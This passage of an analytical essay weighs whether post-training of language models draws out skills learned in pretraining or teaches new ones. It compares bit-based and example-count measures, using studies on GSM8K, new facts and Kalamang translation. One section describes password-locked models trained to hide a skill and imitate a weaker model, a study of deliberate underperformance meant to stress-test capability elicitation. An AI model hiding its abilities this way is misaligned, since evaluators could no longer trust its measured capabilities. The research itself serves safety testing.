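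The number of changed parameters can also overstate how much information fine-tuning adds. Earlier researchers compressed the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, that would still be about 3 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that this is 100 times the length of their largest training set, so sending the data and repeating the training would take far fewer bits.

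### What did post-training change?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared the same models at different stages of training. For Olmo3 7B with random parameters, the best program they found scored 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but it required a program of about 5 million bits (625 kB). The best score on IFEval required about 25 million bits (3 MB). For the pretrained SmolLM3, scores on GSM8K kept rising until the program reached 6.2 GB, about the size of the entire model.

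After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, made almost no difference. The top scores also rose, with SmolLM3's best GSM8K score going from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it much easier to reach. They see this as a precise account of how post-training brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

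Post-training can shorten a program by making an existing skill easier to use or by teaching the model the missing part of the skill, which is then stored in its parameters. The results fit either explanation. The post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the post-trained models may have already learned what the longer programs supplied to the pretrained ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the drop in program length. To separate the effects, they repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but the figures above are for GSM8K and IFEval.

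The comparison also skips the middle stages of training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use "pretrained" to mean the model at the end of the first stage. SmolLM3 then trained on 3.2 trillion more tokens before its post-training, which used only 37.5 billion distinct tokens. Some of the drop in program length may come from these middle stages.

### How far can we trust the lengths?

No procedure can calculate task complexity in general, so all of these lengths are upper bounds, and shorter programs may exist. Some of the bounds are loose, because standard file compression would have shortened the stored models by about a fifth. Vergara-Browne and colleagues left out compression because it could add two hours to each experiment. They also tried combining training examples with a few adjustable parameters, but this didn't produce better programs. They say it is unclear whether their programs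 are already close to the shortest possible or whether this particular idea failed.

Comparisons between stages of training need particular care for this reason. If somebody found a much shorter program for pretrained Olmo3, the effect of post-training would look smaller even though neither model had changed.

The complexity of a task without a model is even harder to estimate, because researchers would have to build the shortest possible mathematics solver from scratch. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore assume that their tasks are complex and cannot calculate how much information a model contains about them. They suggest that measuring this information could help to judge the risk of releasing a model's parameters, since a model that contains little information about a dangerous task would not make the task much easier. This would also require estimating the dangerous task's complexity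 without a model.

Existing Python libraries, including the code that runs language models, don't count towards a program's length either. Somebody could cheat by hiding the whole solution in a library, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they didn't. In theory, switching to a different programming language changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily be several thousand bits. This hardly matters for a 151 kB program but could double the length of a 4,358-bit one.

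There is also no principled value of b or δ at which adaptation stops being superficial, so this version of the hypothesis has no exact point at which it becomes false.

### Is knowledge superficial if the last layer can hold it?

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge gained in post-training as superficial if retraining only the model's output layer can capture it. The output layer converts the result of the earlier layers into a score for each possible next token. The researchers chose this definition because the output layer affects which token the model picks, but not how the earlier layers relate the words of the text to each other.

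To measure this, they froze the rest of the Llama-2 base model and trained a correction to its output layer. The training made the base model's predictions as close as possible to those of Llama-2-chat, Meta's post-trained version. They then tested all three versions on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA (a test of factual answers), and on a set of harmful requests:

| Version of Llama-2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B | Harmful answers, 7B | Harmful answers, 13B |
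|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% | 66% | 80% |
| Base with retrained output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Post-trained | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety, but on average only 58% of the improvement in mathematics. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial, and that the rest involves reasoning and the use of context.

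In one problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen, and the model has to find the total cost. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored how many dozens she bought. With the new output layer, the base model began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out the cost of each kind ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894. The post-trained model followed nearly the same steps and got the right total, $694.

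This example supports the hypothesis more than it might seem to. The new layer couldn't do the multiplications, so the frozen layers must already have been able to, and a different opening was enough to make the model use that ability. Chen and colleagues also extracted a similar correction from the 7-billion-parameter model and attached it to the larger one. It raised the smaller model's GSM8K score by 7.4 points and the larger model's by 10.2. If the correction had contained the mathematics, the larger model would have had no obvious reason to gain more.

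Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to the definition because they see no reason why knowledge should count as superficial only if a single layer can extract it. They also object that retraining the output layer is a poor way to look for a small change that improves a model. When they tried it on Olmo3 7B, it produced long programs with low scores. The output layer is also large. In Llama-2 7B, it has 131 million parameters, which take up 262 MB at 16 bits each.

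The first objection is convincing if "superficial" means that little information is missing. The second is less convincing because Chen and colleagues have a reason, which is that the output layer can't combine information from different parts of a text. A change there is therefore closer to what most people would call a change of style. Looking at where the change occurs preserves the original contrast between format and capability better than counting bits does.

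However, their test can classify an existing skill as deep. A prompt changes the computation in every layer without changing any parameters. If a short prompt gets a model to solve problems that a retrained output layer can't, the model probably already had the skill, but by this definition the improvement isn't superficial. The gap of 9 or 10 points on GSM8K is therefore only weak evidence that Llama-2 learned new mathematics in post-training.

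Short prompts did little for Llama-2's mathematics, though. With the URIAL prompt from Lin and colleagues, the two base models scored 4.9% and 17.7% on GSM8K, well below the versions with a new output layer. Olmo3 32B reached 72.2% with about half a kilobyte of information. It is larger and much newer, and may have already learned much more of the skill in pretraining.

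## Is a low example count a sound cutoff?

Examples are much easier to count than bits, so a cutoff based on examples would be convenient if it worked. To apply it, we choose a number N, such as 1,000, and a target score that the model misses under ordinary prompting. The skill counts as latent if fine-tuning on fewer than N examples gets the model to the target, and as new if getting there takes N or more.

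The rule would be wrong if a model learned a new skill from fewer than N examples, or needed more than N to show a skill it already had. To check for these errors, we need cases where we know before fine-tuning whether the model has the skill.

### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Without the password, the models looked incapable but still had the skill. The researchers then fine-tuned them on good demonstrations, without using the password, and measured how many demonstrations it took to restore the hidden performance.

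On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single demonstration for many passes often recovered most of the model's ability. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. If a model assigns equal probability to four options, the correct choice provides only 2 bits of information.

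A cutoff of 1,000 examples gives the right answer in these cases, but it can fail when the demonstrations are poor. When a weaker model wrote them, performance stayed below the hidden level no matter how many the researchers used. Better demonstrations would have worked here, but somebody looking for an unknown skill may have only poor ones.

The number of examples needed also depends on how the skill was hidden. In a toy experiment, small models learned to apply sequences of simple functions to digits. Models trained with the password from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it in later fine-tuning. Naturally latent skills may need even more examples, because Greenblatt and colleagues had mostly trained their models to perform the hidden skill well, which probably made it easy to bring out.

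### New facts and a new language

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when fine-tuning data contains facts that are new to the model. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, a large set of factual questions, each 170 times with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

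The model did best on held-out questions after 5 to 10 passes through the training set. By then it could answer most of the training questions about known facts but only a small fraction of those about unknown ones. After 50 passes it could answer all the training questions. New facts were therefore much slower to learn, at least for the one model in the study, but it did learn them, from only one example each. Under any cutoff above one example, these new facts would count as latent.

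In the Facts100 experiment, 100 examples were enough to teach a model a good deal about events after its pretraining data ended. So the rule has the same problem on a larger scale, even if nobody would apply it to a single fact.

The half-and-half mixture also had equal numbers of examples for known and unknown facts. The two kinds differed in how many passes the model needed, which the rule ignores.

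Learning part of a language is a more substantial test. Tanzer and colleagues built the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book to test whether a model can learn to translate Kalamang from a grammar book and a few other materials. Two later papers that use the benchmark, *Cartridges* (2025) and *SIEVE* (2026), describe Kalamang as having almost no presence on the web beyond that book.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a small translation model on about 1,200 Kalamang-English sentence pairs from the book. Training took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 34.4 with the entire book in its prompt, and word-by-word dictionary lookup scored 18.9.

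A score of 34 means a rough translation, and the test has only 100 sentences, which Aycock and colleagues describe as short and easy. But the model can hardly have been able to translate Kalamang beforehand. It could already translate between other languages, and it learned enough Kalamang to reach this score from about 16,000 words of text, a small fraction of the length of the *LIMA* training set.

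| Case | Did the model already have it? | Examples needed | Verdict of a cutoff at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden programming skill | Yes | Often 1 | Right |
| Hidden MMLU performance | Yes | A few hundred | Right |
| One new fact | No | 1, with up to 50 passes | Wrong |
| Rough translation into Kalamang | Only the general skill | About 1,200 | Right |

No single cutoff works for every task. A cutoff of 1,500 examples would misclassify Kalamang as something the model already knew, and a cutoff of 100 would misclassify MMLU as new. No value of N would classify both MMLU and the new fact correctly, because the new fact took fewer examples than MMLU, a skill the model already had.

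### What counts as one example?

Whether the model's Kalamang counts as latent also depends on how the training text is divided into examples. Putting two sentence pairs in each example would reduce the count from 1,200 to about 600, and the model's Kalamang would then count as latent. Yet the text would be the same, and the model would presumably learn about as much from it. Splitting examples would raise the count. Each of the 30 conversations in the *LIMA* experiment contained several responses and could have counted as several examples.

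The count also doesn't measure how long the examples are. The s1 training set and the Kalamang sentences each have roughly a thousand examples, but the s1 set contains 4.7 million tokens and the Kalamang set about 16,000 words.

The example count is even less meaningful in reinforcement learning. A run with one training problem is usually counted as having one example, but the model may attempt that problem thousands of times and receive a reward after each attempt. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong carries up to 1 bit of information on average, so 10,000 attempts could provide up to 10,000 bits.

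Researchers could agree on conventions, such as counting every response separately and reporting the number of passes over the data. Reformatting a file would then no longer change whether a dataset falls under the cutoff, but a 20-word sentence would still count the same as a 5,000-word solution.

### A new rule in ten examples

Suppose we invent an operation, a ◇ b = 3a − b, and fine-tune a model on ten examples, such as 4 ◇ 5 = 7 and 2 ◇ 1 = 5. Those two examples are enough to work out the rule if we assume that it adds a multiple of a to a multiple of b. Ten would very likely be enough for a capable model to learn the rule, even though it is as new to the model as an invented cipher would be.

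We would say that a child learns long division, even though it combines multiplication and subtraction, which the child can already do. If new combinations of existing abilities didn't count as new skills, few skills would. So the examples could have taught the model a new skill even if, as a defender might say, it could already multiply and subtract and only had to learn which combination to use.

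A new skill doesn't have to be this simple to fit under the cutoff. Donoway, Joren and colleagues, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe a toy model of a skill made up of n separate concepts. The learner needs to see at least one example of each, and the examples arrive at random. The average number needed to see all n is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For 150 concepts, this comes to about 840 examples. So if one example per concept is enough, a learner could acquire a skill with 150 unfamiliar concepts from fewer than 1,000 examples. If the examples were hand-picked, it would need only 150.

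A low example count cutoff can also mistake an existing ability for a new one when the examples are noisy. Suppose a model can already tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and the only information it lacks is a single bit, whether "1" means favourable or unfavourable. One example is enough if the labels are always correct. But if they are correct only 51% of the time, it takes nearly 6,800 examples for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right.

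### Better learners need fewer examples for new skills too

If a model is good at learning, it will need fewer examples to learn a new skill as well as to show an old one. Aycock and colleagues provide an illustration with Kalamang. Translating into English without help, Gemini scored 12.7 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 12.5. With the book's sentence pairs in the prompt, they scored 33.1 and 22.9. Neither had a meaningful head start, but Gemini got about twice as much out of the same examples. (This was learning from a prompt, but a similar difference could easily arise in fine-tuning.)

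This affects how much we can conclude from a low count. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a skill was latent, after we learn that a small number of examples was enough, are

odds before × P(few examples suffice if latent) / P(few examples suffice if new)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is well above 1, the result is good evidence that the skill was latent, and if it is close to 1, the result hardly matters. Suppose we start out thinking that a skill is equally likely to be latent or new, and that the chances for two models are as follows (all the figures are invented):

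| | Weaker learner | Better learner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a latent skill appears within 1,000 examples | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that a new skill appears within 1,000 examples | 10% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.6 |
| Probability that the skill was latent, given success | 90% | 61% |

Both columns have the same experiment and result, but the result is strong evidence when the learner is weaker and barely changes our estimate from 50% when the learner is better. So success with 1,000 examples may be weaker evidence with a new model than it was with LLaMA in 2023.

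Failure is still evidence that the skill wasn't latent. The better learner has a 5% chance of not showing the skill after 1,000 examples if the skill was latent, and a 40% chance if it wasn't. That likelihood ratio of 1 to 8 lowers the probability that the skill was latent to about 11%.

Searching for a good dataset also weakens the evidence. Suppose a team tries ten training sets on the weaker learner and reports only the one that works. If each has an independent 10% chance of teaching a new skill, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Even if a latent skill were certain to appear, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.5 instead of 9. Real datasets overlap, so the drop would usually be smaller, but the team should still report how many it tried.

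### When is a low count good evidence?

The likelihood ratio can also be used to defend low counts, because a low count is strong evidence that the model already had the skill if learning a new one would almost certainly have taken more examples. That condition is most plausible when we compare results for one model, one type of data and one task, and when the skill goes far beyond what the examples cover.

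LIMO's gain on graduate-level science questions is an example, since 800 mathematics problems are very unlikely to have taught it that much science. If we put that chance at 1% and keep the chance that a latent ability would appear at 95%, the likelihood ratio is 95 and the probability that the scientific knowledge was latent is about 99%, even for a very good learner.

The same reasoning works for most of the cases with known answers. One demonstration of a program contains very little of what a model needs to solve other programming problems, so recovery after one demonstration is good evidence that the model already had the skill. The unknown facts are different because the examples taught the model the facts they contained and almost no others. In a separate experiment, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only unknown facts, and it correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test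 questions about other unknown facts.

Kalamang looks more like the facts, because the translations depended heavily on words supplied in the prompt. When Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini different selections of material, its translation score closely followed the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The grammatical explanations added no significant benefit beyond that.

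This defence gives up a universal cutoff, since whether a skill counts as latent now depends mostly on a judgement about what the examples cover. That judgement can be difficult. Ten examples of the ◇ operation contain only ten pairs of numbers, but the model can then handle thousands of other pairs. If the examples cover only those ten pairs, the skill goes far beyond them and looks latent. To avoid that conclusion, we would have to say that the examples cover the rule itself, which is easy when we invented the rule and harder when the skill is mathematical reasoning.

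### A limit on bits

The most direct fix is to limit bits instead of examples. Joining two examples into one leaves the number of bits about the same, and repeating an example adds none. Excess description length also excludes noise by counting only the bits that help the model predict new answers. In the film review case, sending the 6,800 labels would take nearly 6,800 bits, but only about one of them is useful.

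*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* gives some idea of how low a limit might be. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes and 10,000 hold 20 kB. The trained parameters could store no more than that, but the training itself may have used many examples. Some of the first half of the gap may also be due to format.

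A limit on bits would still count simple new rules as latent abilities. If the two multipliers in the ◇ operation can be any whole numbers from −10 to 10, there are 441 possible rules, and picking one takes fewer than 9 bits. Any limit high enough to be useful would therefore class the operation as latent. The limit is also as arbitrary as the cutoff of 1,000 examples. Like that cutoff, it avoids the problem that, if any amount of training were allowed, even a network with random parameters would count as having every skill.

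### Eliciting and teaching as different learning curves

Donoway and colleagues also propose tracking how the amount of useful information changes as the dataset grows, which requires no fixed cutoff. When training elicits a skill, they expect the excess description length per example to fall steadily, because the model learns what is wanted from the first few examples and the rest add little. When training teaches a skill, the excess per example may rise before it falls.

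Their model of a skill with many concepts shows why. A learner that has met 20 of 150 concepts still fails most new questions, which means much of what it has seen is of little use yet. As it nears full coverage, the examples become useful together. Once it has met every concept, further examples mostly repeat what it has already seen.

They also describe an experiment that changes what a model knows but not its type or task. Before measuring how much information a model needed for a multiplication task, the researchers taught it multiplication in a different notation. The model then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information, as if training were eliciting a skill instead of teaching one. This is much better evidence than a low count alone, because the researchers added the skill themselves and saw the measurement change.

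*Bits That Count* uses the same measure and reports similar results for several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to instruction following. A few bits in a single example were often enough to elicit a large share of a model's best performance, while teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

A gap that large suggests many skills fall clearly on one side or the other, but the method is harder to apply to a small dataset. When a task requires both a format and a new skill, the model usually learns the format first, and the information per example falls before it rises. A researcher with too few examples might see only the fall and conclude that training had elicited the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend excluding formatting from the measurement. This works for a short answer but is difficult for a reasoning trace, where it is unclear which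 parts are format.

The results also depend on the training method, so comparisons are fair only if the method stays the same. The analysis covers supervised fine-tuning and would need more work to cover reinforcement learning. The ◇ operation would probably still look like eliciting an existing ability, because the first examples determine the rule and later ones add no information.

This approach resolves the worry about random networks without a cutoff. A random network learning mathematics should show the pattern that indicates teaching, however much data it gets. Classifying a skill is still arbitrary when some of its parts are already present and others are missing.

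### A limit relative to the whole task

A simple new rule needs few bits, but those bits may be most of what there is to know about it. One could therefore divide the information a model lacks by the information in the whole task. In terms of task complexity, the fraction is

C(T_δ | θ) / C(T_δ)

or the task's complexity with the model's help divided by its complexity without it. If the fraction is close to 0, the model already contained nearly everything. If it is close to 1, the model contributed almost nothing.

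This measure gives a sensible result for the ◇ operation. Even without a language model, the program is only one line long, and most of that line is the rule the model lacked, so the fraction is large and the rule counts as new. The fraction would also be close to 1 for a random network on any ordinary task, which makes this measure the most direct answer to the worry about random networks.

But whether a skill counts as latent depends on how we define the task. Suppose the test consists of long word problems that use ◇. A program that solved them without a language model would have to interpret English, so the denominator becomes enormous while the model still lacks only 9 bits. The fraction is then close to 0, so the skill counts as latent, even though the model would have failed every problem before it learned the rule.

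Nobody can calculate the denominator for realistic tasks either, and someone would still have to decide how small the fraction must be. For now, this fix is more useful for thinking about the problem than for classifying actual models.

### Unlike problems and weaker models

Two other fixes need only ordinary experiments. One is to test the fine-tuned model on problems unlike its training examples. This catches simple memorisation, and it gives the right result for the unknown facts, where training on some facts did not help with others. It also makes the length and number of examples matter less, because we can check directly whether the examples contain what the test requires.

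But a newly learned habit, such as checking one's work, can also transfer widely, so LIMO's gain in science is weaker evidence that the model could already reason this way than that it already had the scientific knowledge.

Testing for transfer also requires a judgment about which problems are different enough from the training examples. Transfer alone doesn't show that a model had the ability before training, since a randomly initialized network put through all of pretraining would also do well on many unfamiliar problems. The training set still has to be small or narrow compared with the skill.

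The other experiment is to give the same data to a weaker model, as in the comparison of LIMO with an older Qwen model. If only the stronger model learns the skill, it must have started with something the weaker one lacked. The worry about random networks is useful here, because a random network is the weakest model available for comparison. If it learns nothing from 1,000 examples and a pretrained model learns a great deal, pretraining clearly contributed something.

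One model may do better than another with the same examples because it is better at learning, even if it didn't already have the ability being tested. Gemini and Llama got very different results from the same Kalamang sentences, even though the language was new to both. Llama's weaker result therefore doesn't show that Gemini already knew Kalamang.

The ideal comparison would use two models that learn equally well and differ only in whether they have the skill. Donoway and colleagues came close by teaching multiplication to one copy of a model beforehand. Such a comparison is much harder to arrange for mathematical reasoning, because training that adds or removes such a broad skill would probably also change how well the model learns. The choice of a weaker model therefore remains partly arbitrary.

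### Doing without a cutoff

Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold and report the whole trade-off between program length and score. Researchers who did the same would report how well a model performs after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, or after one kilobyte and one megabyte of added information, without having to decide whether the model already had the skill.

A graded scale removes the sudden change at the cutoff. With a limit of 1,000, a skill that takes 999 examples is latent and one that takes 1,000 is new, though nothing important separates them. A graded scale also mostly resolves the worry about random networks. We could say that a random network has some tiny degree of mathematical skill without claiming much, because its curve would stay near zero until we added an enormous amount of information.

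The scale still needs a unit, and a curve plotted against the number of examples has all the problems of counting examples. Even in bits, the scale cannot distinguish skill from format, since the ◇ rule and a reminder to put the answer in a box might take the same number of bits.

Some decisions need a threshold anyway, and the purpose of the decision can help set it. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether someone with little money could fine-tune a released model to do something dangerous. It hardly matters here whether the fine-tuning would elicit an old skill or teach a new one. The number of examples matters as part of what the fine-tuning would require, along with the effort of finding them and the price of training. A reasonable threshold would depend on what such a person could manage.
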